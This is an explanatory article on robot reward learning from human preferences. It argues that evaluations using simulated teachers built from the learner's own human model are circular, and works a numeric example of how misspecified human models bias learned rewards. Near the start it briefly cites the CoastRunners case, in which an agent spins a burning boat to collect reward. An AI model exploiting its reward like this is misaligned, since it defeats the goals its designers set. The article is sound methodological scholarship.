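# Circular tests of robot reward learning: simulated teachers built from the learner's own human model

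## How robots learn rewards from people, and why tests use simulated teachers

Reward learning is a way to give robots and other software agents a goal without writing it by hand. An algorithm called the learner collects a person's responses, such as choices between two video clips or demonstrations of a task, and uses them to estimate what the person wants. To do this, it needs a formula for how people respond, called its human model. Researchers often test a learner by replacing the person with a simulated teacher, a program that answers the learner's questions according to a goal the experimenter has chosen. If that program uses the learner's own human model, the test is circular. The learner's assumption about people is true by construction, so the result doesn't show how well the learner would work if the assumption were false.

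### Reward functions

Most of these methods come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries out actions and shifts towards those that lead to more reward. A reward function assigns a number to each situation and action. The sum of those numbers over a stretch of behaviour is called its return, though many versions give later rewards somewhat less weight. Training pushes the agent towards behaviour with a high return.

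Writing a good reward function is difficult, and agents exploit mistakes in it. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The aim was to finish the race quickly, but the agent collected the most reward by spinning its boat in a circle while it was on fire and hitting other boats. For tasks like cooking or driving, it is hard even to list what the reward function should include.

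Reward learning instead estimates the function from people's judgements or demonstrations. Most commonly, a person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the better one. The clips in Muslimani and Taylor's own study lasted about two seconds each, and participants could replay them or declare them equally good. Alternatively, in inverse reinforcement learning, a person shows the robot what to do and the learner infers which reward function would make that behaviour a sensible choice. A demonstration carries more information than a single choice. But as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, somebody has to be able to do the task well, the robot has difficulty outperforming its demonstrator, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Demonstrations are also generally consistent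 with more than one reward function.

### The human model

One formula can cover both comparisons and demonstrations if the learner treats almost every response as a choice from a set of options. Kaufmann and colleagues credit this idea to Jeon and colleagues (2020). For a comparison, the set contains two clips. For a demonstration, it contains every movement the person could have shown. An emergency stop also fits, because the person chooses between letting the robot carry on and halting it at some moment. The learner treats the halt as a choice of the movement in which the robot runs up to that moment and then stands still.

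The usual human model for such choices is Boltzmann-rational choice. Write R(c) for the return of option c. Then

P(person chooses c) = exp(β · R(c)) / Σ exp(β · R(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the options c′ in the set. Better options are more likely, but worse ones keep some chance. The rationality constant β, which ranges from zero upwards, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every option is equally likely whatever its return, and as β goes to infinity the person always picks the best.

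The exponential formula follows exactly if people perceive the value of each option with a random error drawn from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) and take whichever option looks best at that moment. Normally distributed errors give a slightly different model, named after the psychologist Thurstone. Another important reason to use the Boltzmann version is that it has a simple closed form that is easy to optimise. It also assumes that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. Kaufmann and colleagues note that real people may well violate this assumption.

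With only two options, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model:

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (R(A) − R(B)))).

The two returns affect the model's prediction only through their difference. In an invented example, a robot arm carries a full cup. In clip A it moves slowly and keeps the cup level, and in clip B it hurries and spills a little. If A has a return of 2 for a given person and B has a return of 1, the model gives a 50% chance that the person picks A when β = 0, 73% when β = 1 and 95% when β = 3.

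The same formula makes β hard to measure. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a researcher cannot tell from the answers alone whether a person is reliable with mild preferences or unreliable with strong ones. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that estimating β requires calibration questions for which the researcher already knows the reward, and that most tasks offer none. The standard Bradley-Terry setup in this field fixes β at 1.

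### Fitting a reward to the answers

A learner can use the human model in two ways. The Bayesian way is to keep a probability for each candidate reward function and update it after every answer. The learner multiplies the old probability by the chance that the human model gives to that answer under that candidate, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the cup example has two candidates. The "careful" one gives A a return of 2 and B a return of 1, and the "hurried" one reverses these numbers. The learner starts with even odds and the person picks A. With β = 1, the probability of the careful candidate rises to 73%, and a second answer of the same kind takes it to 88%. With β = 3, a single answer takes it to 95%, because the learner assumes that the person's answers are more reliable.

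A full set of probabilities also lets the learner identify where it is uncertain and choose informative questions. This requires more computation, so Bayesian learners tend to use simple reward functions, such as a weighted sum of a few features like speed and tilt.

For more complicated tasks, researchers usually make the reward function a neural network and train it with a cross-entropy loss. The loss for each answer is minus the logarithm of the probability that the human model assigns to that answer, given the network's current rewards. With β = 1, if the network's reward for A is one point higher than its reward for B, the answer "A" gives a loss of 0.31. If the reward for B is one point higher, the same answer gives a loss of 1.31, and training raises A's reward relative to B's nearly three times as strongly. The total loss over many answers is lowest for the reward function that makes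 the recorded answers most probable. A Bayesian learner that started with no preference among reward functions would also rate this one highest. Some learners train several networks and use the disagreement between them to approximate Bayesian uncertainty with less computation.

### One test run

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, describes a typical test. The experimenter takes a task that already has a reward function, such as making a simulated four-legged robot walk, and treats that function as the true reward, which is kept hidden from the learner.

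The robot moves about, mostly aimlessly at first, and the learner picks pairs of clips from the recordings. For each pair, a program adds up the true reward in each clip and returns a preference. The simplest such program is the oracle teacher, which always chooses the clip with the higher sum. Another draws its answer at random using the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and it is a matched teacher if the learner assumes those same probabilities. The learner fits its reward network to the answers, and the robot trains on the network's output as if it were the true reward. The robot's new behaviour provides clips for new questions, and the cycle repeats until the learner has used its allotted number of questions.

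Lee and colleagues score a trained robot by dividing the true reward it earns by the true reward earned by a robot trained on that reward directly. A score of 1 means that the robot that learned from answers did as well as the one trained on the true reward. For tasks with a clear end state, such as pressing a button, they measure the share of attempts that succeed. Because results vary from run to run, they repeat each experiment ten times and average the middle half of the results.

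The same scheme works for other kinds of answer. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) study a learner that takes ratings ("bad", "neutral", "good") instead of comparisons. Their program computes the true return of a recorded movement and assigns a rating according to which of several fixed bands the return falls in. Comparisons remain the usual case, though. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers had mostly generated synthetic feedback as preferences.

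Kharyal and colleagues also score the learned reward function directly. They rank a set of movements by the learned reward and by the true one, then measure how closely the two rankings agree. This score can disagree with how well the robot performs. Many different reward functions lead to the same best behaviour, so a robot can do well with a learned reward that ranks movements poorly. A robot can also do badly with a reward that ranks ordinary movements correctly, if that reward is wrong about other movements the robot finds during training.

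### Why researchers simulate the teacher

The most obvious reason to use simulated teachers is that collecting answers from people takes a lot of time. In Muslimani and Taylor's study with people, a session took between an hour and an hour and a half and yielded 40 or 48 comparisons per participant, depending on the task. They chose the two tasks, balancing a pole and balancing a pole on a moving cart, because few answers are enough to solve them. Comparing two algorithms took 19 sessions with 16 people. With a program as teacher, they tested four existing algorithms, each with and without their improvement, on nine tasks with five random seeds apiece. With human teachers, those tests would have taken 180 sessions even if every task had been as short as the pole tasks, and most are harder. Some tasks need thousands of answers. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017),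 an early and much-cited demonstration of the approach, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari video games with 5,500 human answers each. For comparison, they ran the same method with 350, 700 and 1,400 answers from an oracle teacher.

Simulated teachers also make tests repeatable. A program applies the same rule to every question, so two algorithms learn from the same teacher, and any difference in their results comes from the algorithms or from chance. People tire, and the order of the questions can affect their answers. Kaufmann and colleagues cite psychological research indicating that people often construct their preferences while being asked about them, which would mean the learner has no fixed quantity to recover. A program also lets the experimenter change one of the teacher's habits at a time, such as its rate of careless errors, and see the effect.

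The third obstacle is that nobody can look up a person's true reward, and more money and patience would not change that. Lee and colleagues give this as their reason for simulating people, since a benchmark requires something to score against and a real person's reward is unavailable. Researchers can ask the same person new questions and check how many answers the learned reward predicts, but this measures agreement with the person's answers, including any errors, and those answers are only evidence of what the person wants.

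Studies with human participants usually avoid this problem by telling people what to want. Muslimani and Taylor told participants that the pole should swing up and balance, that a clip in which it swings higher is better, and that rapid full circles are usually worse than hardly moving. The task's built-in reward is then a fair measure only to the extent that participants adopt the goal. However, when Kharyal and colleagues asked eight people to rate recorded robot movements, the participants frequently gave different ratings to movements with nearly the same built-in return. The researchers take this as a sign that people care about things the built-in reward leaves out, but inconsistent rating would produce the same pattern, and a score on the built-in reward cannot distinguish the two explanations.

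### How common simulation is

Kharyal and colleagues justify their own human study by stating that, in the literature from 2012 to 2024, researchers had validated less than half of the proposed algorithms with human participants other than the authors. The figure comes from Muslimani and Taylor, who surveyed 45 studies of learning from preferences and listed 22 with non-author participants and 23 without. Metcalf and colleagues (2023) appears in both lists, so the share is about half, either exactly or slightly under, depending on which list is correct.

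Muslimani and Taylor found the papers through Google searches on three phrases and by following citations to two popular works, Christiano and colleagues (2017) and the 2021 paper that introduced PEBBLE, a widely used algorithm. They left out papers available only as preprints, purely theoretical papers, and anything on language models. They included work on robots learning from demonstrations or physical corrections only if it also dealt with preferences. The figure therefore describes only preference learning, the strand of reward learning where simulated teachers are easiest to build.

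The share of papers with no outside participants also differs slightly from the share that rely on simulation. It includes papers whose authors answered the questions themselves as well as papers that used only a program, so the simulation-only share may be lower than half. On the other hand, a paper with a human study can still rely mainly on simulated teachers. Muslimani and Taylor's own paper has 36 comparisons with a program as teacher, across nine tasks, but used human teachers on only two tasks.

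The 22 studies with outside participants rarely had many. Eighteen reported a number, ranging from 4 to 143 with a median of 19. Only 41% of the studies with human participants included non-experts, and none gave what Muslimani and Taylor considered enough information about who the participants were. The survey did not record what rule the simulated teachers used to answer, or whether the learner assumed the same rule.

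## When the simulated teacher and the learner share one human model

Muslimani and Taylor counted how often researchers test without outside participants. Whether such a test is circular depends on how the simulated teacher answers. In some papers it follows the learner's formula exactly, while in others it shares only parts of that formula.

### What the two can share

A simulated teacher is a matched teacher if

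P_teacher(a | q) = P_learner(a | q, R*, β)

for every answer a and every question q that the learner could ask. Here P_learner is the learner's human model, R* is the true reward and β is the value that the learner uses. The answers must also be independent of one another, because the learner multiplies their probabilities as if each came from a fresh draw. A program that grew careless after fifty questions would not be matched, even if its first fifty answers followed the formula.

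The equation combines five assumptions, and a teacher can share some without the others:

- The response rule is the formula that turns rewards into answer probabilities, such as Boltzmann-rational choice.
- The rationality constant is the value of β in that formula.
- The reward features are the quantities that the reward function can depend on. If a learner knows only the speed and tilt of the cup, it cannot represent a person who dislikes the noise of the motor.
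- The set of options is what the teacher supposedly chose from. It matters most for demonstrations, where the learner may count movements that the person could not perform or never thought of.
- The meaning of the question is what the teacher takes it to ask. The usual learner assumes that people compare the total reward in two clips, but someone might judge only how each clip ends.

| Overlap | What the simulated teacher does | What it still shares with the learner |
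|---|---|---|
| Full match | Follows the learner's formula with the same β | All five parts |
| Same rule, another β | Is more or less reliable than the learner assumes | Rule, features, options, meaning |
| Same rule, another reward form | Values something that the learner's reward function cannot express | Rule, β, options, meaning |
| Another rule | Applies a different formula to the same kind of reward | Features, options, meaning |
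| No overlap | Differs in every part | Nothing |

The order is only a rough guide to how much a difference matters. A different β can even make no difference, because β and the scale of the rewards trade off. Suppose the teacher answers with β = 3 and the careful clip is worth one point more than the hurried one. A learner that fixes β at 1 can fit these answers perfectly by learning a gap of three points. Its rewards are all three times too large, but they rank the clips correctly, so the human model is not misspecified. A learner that also fixes the scale of its rewards can't make this adjustment, and it will treat the answers as less reliable than they are.

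The oracle teacher is the limit of Boltzmann choice as β goes to infinity. No finite reward function reproduces it exactly, but a learner can approximate it arbitrarily closely by widening the gaps between its rewards. An oracle therefore nearly matches a Boltzmann learner's human model. It has the same reward features, options and meaning of the question, but makes none of the random errors that the model assumes.

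Programs rarely reach the "no overlap" end of the table, because an experimenter has to give the program a reward on which to base its answers, and usually writes that reward in terms of quantities the simulator already records. Even teachers with deliberate flaws, such as those in Lee and colleagues' benchmark, start from the same summed reward as the oracle.

### Cases from published method sections

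*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) is a nearly pure example of a full match. It proposes a new way for a learner to choose which questions to ask. Earlier methods pick the question whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the reward's parameters. The new method picks the question that should bring the remaining candidate rewards closest to agreement on something practical, such as how to rank movements. To test it, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues simulate answers with the Boltzmann formula and tune β until about 95% of the answers agree with the true reward. For a single pair of clips, agreement reaches 95% when the rewards differ by about 2.9 divided by β.

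The researchers assume that the learner has a model of human responses, which it uses to update its beliefs. They never state that this model's β equals the teacher's, but they give only one response formula, so the two models probably match fully. The true rewards also have the form that the learner expects. In one experiment, they are random weights on the learner's own 15 features. In another, a simulated robot arm feeds a patient, and the learner has to infer where the spoon should go.

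The researchers therefore use the Boltzmann formula in the same experiment to produce the answers, interpret them and help choose the next question. The formula is also part of two of the three scores they use to compare methods.

A third experiment uses Reddit comments from the Stanford Human Preferences Dataset. The learner is meant to learn what counts as good writing in a forum on veterinary questions, then apply this to a forum on philosophy. The comments are real, but Ellis and colleagues simulate the judgements by drawing 50 random sets of weights on measures such as reading difficulty and sentiment, each representing one person's view of good writing. Their abstract describes this as a problem "with real datasets", which is accurate about the comments but could easily mislead a reader about the preferences.

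Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues (2024) study the "another β" case in *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints*. They train a neural network to identify three preferences, for example whether the user wants the cupboards left closed, from ten answers about a robot that sets a table. The network has no explicit human model but learns one from simulated training answers. The researchers generate these answers with the Boltzmann formula at β = 10, 1 or 0.5, or without errors, and test each network at all four noise levels.

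A network trained at β = 10 identified all three preferences in 65% of cases when the test answers also came from β = 10, but in only 22% when they came from β = 1. The network trained at β = 1 identified them in only 13% of cases on the β = 1 test, although its β matched. Knowing the correct β cannot make an ideal learner do worse on average, so this network probably learned little from its very noisy training data. The experiment therefore mixes the effect of a wrong β with the difficulty of training. All its answers also follow one response rule.

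*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) varies the form of the reward. Its learner models the reward with a Gaussian process, a flexible curve with an estimate of its own uncertainty. The learner assumes normally distributed errors, the Thurstone variant of the human model, and the simulated teacher answers according to the same equation. The true reward is sometimes a weighted sum of the features and sometimes a quadratic function of them. A competing learner that allows only weighted sums gave erratic results on the quadratic rewards, while the Gaussian process coped with both. The experiments therefore test how the learners handle different reward forms, but they don't test the response rule, which never changed.

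The same paper includes a study in which ten people taught a real robot to play mini-golf. With 15 questions per method, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of held-out answers and the weighted-sum learner 62%. Each person supplied only five held-out answers, so the gap is about six answers out of fifty. Its direction still makes sense, because a weighted sum of shot speed and angle is always highest at an extreme, and some people preferred a target in the middle. The simulation had also shown this limitation, which does not depend much on how people make errors.

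The assumption about people can also concern how long they take to answer. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that use response times as well as choices, on the theory that quick answers signal strong preferences. In two of its simulated datasets, the typical response time is 10 / (1 + gap), where the gap is the difference in reward between the two options. A gap of 0 gives 10 time units and a gap of 4 gives 2. RtRegression, one of the competing learners, assumes this same curve.

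On error-free data, where RtRegression's human model exactly matched the simulated teacher's, its estimates of preference strength had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ones. The researchers' own method, which uses only the order of the response times, reached 0.66, and a learner that ignored time reached 0.52. The researchers then divided the comparisons into five groups and multiplied the times in each by a different random factor, as if some annotators were slower than others, which is true of any real group. RtRegression fell to 0.23, the lowest of the three, while the other two barely changed.

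ResponseRank assumes that, within a group, faster answers go with stronger preferences. All the simulated datasets satisfy this assumption, at least on average, including one that uses a drift-diffusion model, a psychological model in which evidence accumulates noisily until it reaches a threshold and triggers a choice. But on MultiPref, a dataset of people's judgements on chatbot answers, Kaufmann and colleagues found that response time was not useful. They suggest that the annotators' extra tasks, such as writing justifications, obscured the relationship. Varying the simulated teacher had exposed RtRegression's assumption but not ResponseRank's, which every version of the teacher shared.

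*Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) uses different response rules for the simulated teacher and the learner. The teacher sorts short recordings of a robot into categories such as running, or marks them irrelevant. For each category, it averages the matching task reward over 25 time steps, divides by a threshold and caps the result at 1. It then takes the highest-scoring category and gives that label with a probability equal to the score. The learner fits a softmax classifier, which applies the exponential formula of Boltzmann choice to scores summed over the steps.

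The two rules are more similar than they look. Suppose the threshold is 1 and each step inside a target area earns a reward of 1. As the number of steps inside rises from 5 to 20, the log odds that the teacher gives the label rise by 0.8 to 1.0 for every five steps. With a summed score the rise would be constant, so the learner can match the teacher well in this range. The rules differ at the ends, where the teacher's choice becomes certain but the softmax's never does.

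Hussonnois and colleagues also labelled 400 recordings themselves in a simple navigation task, and their labels disagreed with the simulated ones 30% of the time. They attributed this partly to randomness but mainly to the hand-written reward. When a path ended just outside the target area, the simulated teacher rejected it, but the human labellers often accepted it. A more elaborate error formula would not have fixed this, because the humans and the simulated teacher used different criteria for reaching the target. The learned skills still looked similar under both kinds of labels, which is encouraging, but the labellers were the researchers themselves and the comparison was visual.

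Software can leave researchers free to choose a simulated teacher that differs from the learner's human model. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021) describes a library of preference-learning algorithms, and its diagram shows the actual human and the assumed human model as separate components. Researchers can supply any human model with adjustable parameters. The paper specifies no simulated teacher, so whoever designs an experiment decides whether the actual human is a person, a copy of the assumed model or something else.

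### The "inverse crime"

Applied mathematicians call this kind of test an inverse crime. An inverse problem is the task of working out a hidden cause from its effects, such as an object's shape from the sound waves it scatters. Solving it requires a forward model, which predicts the waves a given shape would produce. Researchers often test their methods on synthetic waves, and they commit an inverse crime if they generate those waves with the same forward model that the method uses. David Colton and Rainer Kress, who use the term, ask in their textbook *Inverse Acoustic and Electromagnetic Scattering Theory* that the program producing the data have no connection with the one under test. Armand Wirgin's paper *The inverse crime* (2004) also counts cases where the two use nearly the same ingredients, and it re-examines Colton and Kress's view that such tests are trivial.

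In reward learning, the hidden reward corresponds to the shape, the simulated teacher's answers to the waves, and the human model to the forward model. In both fields, a good result shows that the method can invert its own forward model.

However, these remedies do not carry over so easily to reward learning. Physicists have good reasons to trust the wave equation, so their main worry is often numerical error. If both programs solve the equation on the same grid of points, their errors cancel. Generating the data on a finer grid, or with another kind of solver, removes much of the problem. Reward-learning researchers don't have a more accurate equation for human choice that they could use in the same way. Adding random errors does not help much either, because the Boltzmann formula already includes them in the form the learner expects.

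Engineers can also test a scanner on a real object whose shape they know. Reward learning has only a rough equivalent, in studies like Muslimani and Taylor's that tell participants what to want.

### Leakage, overfitting and parameter recovery

A matched test can be free of other well-known flaws, such as test-set leakage, where examples from the test also appear in the training data. Narcomey and colleagues guard against leakage by dividing about 2.6 million simulated examples into training, validation and test sets that share no pairs of robot movements and no user preferences. But the same formula produces the answers in all three sets, so good performance on the test set shows only that the network generalises to new questions and new simulated users who follow that formula.

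Overfitting means that a learner picks up accidents of a limited sample, and more data usually reduces it. When the simulated teacher and the learner share a human model, more data helps the learner recover the simulated reward but doesn't reduce the doubt about whether that model describes real people.

The established practice most similar to a matched test is parameter recovery, which is good practice in psychology. Before fitting a mathematical model to real behaviour, psychologists often generate artificial data from the model, using parameters they have chosen, and check that their fitting procedure returns those parameters. If it cannot, its estimates from real data mean little. This test is matched by design. The psychologists then fit the model to real behaviour and compare it with rival models, which can provide evidence against it. A matched test in reward learning becomes a problem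 when researchers skip that step and present the recovery check as evidence about people.

### What matched tests are good for

The best argument for matched teachers is that some questions can be answered only with one. Suppose an experimenter draws the true reward at random from the learner's own starting probabilities, and a matched teacher answers. If a Bayesian learner then names a set of rewards to which it gives 90% probability, that set must, by the laws of probability, contain the true reward in 90% of runs. If it does so in only 70%, the code contains an error or some approximation is too crude. With any other teacher, an inaccurate human model could also explain the shortfall. Approximations are common. For example, Bıyık and colleagues' Gaussian-process learner uses one that is faster but less accurate than an available alternative.

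Matched teachers also isolate the choice of questions. One older method, volume removal, looks for questions to which every answer seems equally likely. Two identical clips fit this description perfectly, since the model gives each a 50% chance, and yet the answer is worthless. The alternative is to maximise the information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | reward),

where H is the uncertainty of the answer in bits and the average runs over the candidate rewards. For identical clips, the answer is a coin toss whether or not the learner knows the reward, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. Bıyık and colleagues prove that their Gaussian-process version also gives such a question the lowest possible value. Nobody had to question a single person to find the flaw in volume removal or to establish that the replacement avoids it.

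Ellis and colleagues' comparison belongs in the same category, because the methods they compare differ only in how they choose questions. They report improvements of up to 85% over the information-gain method when the learned reward has to work in a new setting. Part of the reason is that the information-gain method asks about parameters that hardly affect the new setting, which has little to do with human error. But the size of the improvement can depend on human error, because each method uses the Boltzmann formula to predict how informative an answer will be, and those predictions are wrong if the formula is wrong.

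A third use of matched tests is to estimate how well a method can do if the human model holds. If a method needs 500 answers from a matched teacher to learn a simple task, a researcher has good reason to improve it before recruiting anyone. The learner may do better than the estimate when the teacher's β is higher than the learner assumes, because such a teacher can give less noisy answers.

When the simulated teacher follows the same human model that the learner assumes, failure is stronger evidence than success, because a method that cannot learn from the teacher it assumes is unlikely to learn from one that behaves differently. Success supports claims about learning speed, question choice or the correctness of the code only for people who answer according to that model. It doesn't show how many answers real people would have to give, or whether the method is robust to human error in general.

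In their abstract, Narcomey and colleagues call their approach promising "even under varying levels of noise in simulated user choices", and their experiment supports that. In their discussion, they say they studied noisy-rational choices "because they model real human feedback". Their simulated answers could not have contradicted this second claim.

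## Why such a test cannot show that the human model is wrong

Collecting more simulated answers would not have tested Narcomey and colleagues' claim about real people either, because of how a learner treats answers that its human model describes badly. Statisticians worked out the general theory of this problem long before anyone trained robots on preferences.

### Where the estimate settles

A learner that minimises its cross-entropy loss is doing maximum likelihood estimation. Classical results say that the estimate converges on the truth as the data grow, but they assume that the model contains the truth. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) shows that when it doesn't, the estimate still converges to a well-defined limit, which may or may not be the quantity the researcher wants. White credits Berk and Huber with first examining whether the estimate converges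 in this case. Berk worked on Bayesian methods, so a learner can't avoid the problem by keeping a probability for every candidate reward.

Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, gives a short derivation that carries over to comparisons. Write p for the probability that the real teacher picks option A in a given question, and m(R) for the probability that the human model predicts under reward R. As the answers accumulate, the learner's average loss on that question approaches

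loss(R) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ m(R)),

where KL(p ‖ m) = p · ln(p/m) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − m)).

H(p) measures the randomness in the teacher's answers (in natural logarithms, not bits), and the learner's choice of reward does not affect it. The other term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the predicted answers are from the real ones. It is never negative and equals zero only if m = p. The learner therefore chooses the reward whose predicted answers have the smallest divergence from the real ones, averaged over the questions it asked.

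The learned reward then has two kinds of error:

learned reward = true reward + offset + sampling error.

The sampling error comes from the limited number of random answers, and quadrupling the number of questions roughly halves it. The offset is the gap between the true reward and the reward the learner settles on, and it stays the same size however many answers of the same kind the learner collects. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing White's later book on the subject, notes that estimates often still scatter in a bell curve when the model is badly wrong. Repeated runs can therefore look sound while clustering around the wrong reward.

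A matched teacher's answers follow the human model under the true reward R*, so p = m(R*) for every question. The divergence at R* is then zero, its lowest possible value, and the offset disappears. Other rewards may also reach zero if they predict the same answers as R* to the questions asked, but better questions can separate them from R*.

### A worked example

Suppose a robot arm carries objects across a crowded table, and a person cares about its speed and its clearance, the distance it keeps from obstacles. The true reward is 1 × speed + 2 × clearance. The learner has to find the two weights using the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1. In half of its questions, the two clips differ only by one unit of speed, and in the other half only by one unit of clearance.

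Each kind of question depends on one weight, so the learner can read that weight directly from the answers. If the teacher picks the better clip with probability p, the fitted weight is ln(p / (1 − p)). Four simulated teachers with the same true reward give these results after a very large number of questions:

| Teacher | Picks the faster clip | Picks the clip with more clearance | Learned weights (speed, clearance) | Clearance weight ÷ speed weight |
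|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, β = 1 | 73.1% | 88.1% | (1, 2) | 2 |
| Same rule, β = 2 | 88.1% | 98.2% | (2, 4) | 2 |
| β = 1, with 10% of answers flipped at random | 68.5% | 80.5% | (0.78, 1.42) | 1.82 |
| β = 1, but overlooks clearance half the time | 73.1% | 69.0% | (1, 0.80) | 0.80 |

The β = 2 teacher only changes the scale of the weights. Flipping answers makes the learned reward slightly less accurate, because it pulls high rates towards 50% more strongly than low ones and so shrinks the larger weight more. The learned reward then misranks only movements that are nearly equal under the true reward. For example, a movement that is 1.9 units faster but has one unit less clearance is slightly worse under the true reward (1.9 − 2 = −0.1) but slightly better under the learned one.

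The forgetful teacher causes the serious error. It answers clearance questions correctly 88.1% of the time when it notices the difference and guesses when it doesn't, for an average of 69.0%. The learner cannot represent forgetting, so from the 69.0% it estimates that clearance matters less than speed, when it actually matters twice as much.

With more questions, the learner is more likely to rank speed above clearance, which is the wrong order. With 100 questions, sampling error shifts each weight by about 0.3 in a typical run, and the learner makes this mistake in about 67% of runs. It does so in about 92% of runs with 1,000 questions and in practically all runs with 10,000. The clearance weight is on average about 1.2 too low at all three question counts. A Bayesian learner would become steadily more certain of the wrong order.

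### Why the data look fine

The learned weights (1, 0.80) predict answer rates of 73.1% and 69.0% on the two kinds of question. These are exactly the forgetful teacher's rates, so no other reward function or human model could fit the answers better. The true reward fits them worse. It predicts 88.1% on clearance questions, which gives an average loss of 0.75 per answer, compared with 0.62 for the learned reward. After fifty clearance answers, a Bayesian learner that began with even odds would typically rate the true clearance weight almost 600 times less probable than 0.80.

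Checking the learned reward on new answers doesn't help if the new questions are of the same two kinds, because the learner predicts those answers as well as possible. White's tests for a wrong model don't help either. They compare the curvature of the loss at its minimum with the variance of the loss gradient across individual answers, two quantities that match when the model is right. For a comparison question, these are m(1 − m) and p(1 − p), which are equal here because the learner has fitted m = p.

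The error appears only in questions that trade speed against clearance. Suppose clip A is one unit faster and clip B has one unit more clearance. The true reward favours B by one point. The forgetful teacher picks A 26.9% of the time when it notices clearance and 73.1% of the time when it doesn't, which averages to 50.0%. The learner predicts that the teacher will pick A 54.9% of the time, because the learner's speed weight is 0.20 higher than its clearance weight.

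The gap is only about five percentage points, so a researcher would need about 800 answers to this one question to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Adding such questions to the training data doesn't correct the order of the weights either. If the learner divides its questions equally among the three kinds, its weights converge to about (0.93, 0.87), which still give speed the larger weight.

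A more flexible reward function would not solve the problem, because the human model is misspecified whatever form the reward takes. Any reward function assigns one number each to the plain clip, the faster clip and the clip with more clearance. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds of choosing one clip over another are the difference between their numbers. The forgetful teacher's log odds are 1 for choosing the faster clip over the plain one and 0.80 for choosing the clip with more clearance over the plain one. The log odds of choosing the faster clip over the one with more clearance would then have to be 0.20, but they are zero, so no three numbers fit all three comparisons.

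None of this can happen with a matched teacher, because it picks A 26.9% of the time, the same rate that the learner's model predicts. The two also agree on every other possible question.

### The argument and its objections

The case against using matched tests as evidence about people has three premises:

1. Researchers run the test to predict how well a method will work with people.
2. People depart from the human model in ways that cause an offset.
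3. A matched teacher sets the offset to zero for every method, whatever its human model.

If all three hold, the test omits the part of the error that more questions cannot remove. A method with a poor human model can score as well as one with a good model if each learns from a teacher built from its own model. Because no person took part, the result would be the same whether the human model described people well or badly, so it should not change anyone's opinion of that model.

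#### The purpose of the test

One could object that researchers don't run these tests to make predictions about people. The argument indeed doesn't apply to tests that only check the code or compare ways of choosing questions, as long as the researchers limit their conclusions to those purposes.

Researchers care about which method wins, but the ranking, like the scores, may not carry over to people, even if the methods share a human model. Two such methods must also ask the same mix of questions to have the same offset and differ only in sampling error. In the example, the forgetful teacher leads to (1, 0.80) or (0.93, 0.87) depending on whether the learner asks trade-off questions, while a matched teacher leads to (1, 2) in both cases. Methods for choosing questions differ in their mix, so they can have different offsets with the same person.

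Robots ask so few questions that sampling error may matter more than the offset, depending on the offset's size. In the example, after 20 questions, ten of them about clearance, the sampling error in the clearance weight is typically about 0.7. The forgetful teacher's offset is larger, at 1.2, but the offset from flipped answers is smaller, at about 0.6. Sampling error could therefore matter more for a particular task and group of people, but a researcher would need human answers to find out.

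#### Whether people cause an offset

The Boltzmann formula allows for random mistakes, but the example shows that the type of mistake matters more than the number. The forgetful teacher picks the better clip in 71% of its answers overall and the teacher with flipped answers in about 74%, yet only the forgetful one reverses the order.

Real people probably overlook things, because they have limited working memory and can't attend to every feature of a task at once (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026, *Asking Smarter Questions*). The human model in that paper gives each feature its own rationality constant, and a value of zero means that the person ignored the feature. In this model, the forgetful teacher's constant for clearance switches at random between one and zero.

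Merker and colleagues use the model to test whether a robot should explain to people what to focus on, for example by saying that it is unsure how close it may come to a person. In their simulations, a teacher without an explanation attends to every feature equally and answers according to the full true reward. A teacher with an explanation considers only the features the robot named. In all four settings, the standard learning method levelled off at worse results with explanations than without them. This is unsurprising, since a teacher that already considers every feature only loses information by ignoring some of them.

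In a follow-up study, 12 people answered ten questions per task about a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee. This time the explanations significantly improved the learned reward, and participants rated the questions as easier to answer with them. The obvious interpretation is that people overlook features unless someone points them out, whereas the simulated teacher never overlooked any, even without an explanation.

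But the explanation also changed how the learner interpreted the answers, because the learner then ignored features the robot hadn't named. The study can't separate this from the effect on people's attention. Not everyone responded as the model assumes, either. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance them all.

The most serious objection is that people may depart from the model so little that it doesn't matter. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, accept that researchers will never have a perfect human model, and show that under certain conditions a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. This is a reason for optimism about reward learning in general, but it doesn't make the matched test sufficient. To use the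 result, a researcher has to know how far the human model is from real behaviour, and a matched test sets this distance to zero instead of measuring it.

#### Whether the test removes every offset

Researchers usually repeat simulations with many true rewards and random seeds, but this does not make the test tougher. The divergence is zero at the true reward whichever one the experimenter picks, so the offset is always zero, and averaging over many true rewards reduces only the sampling error.

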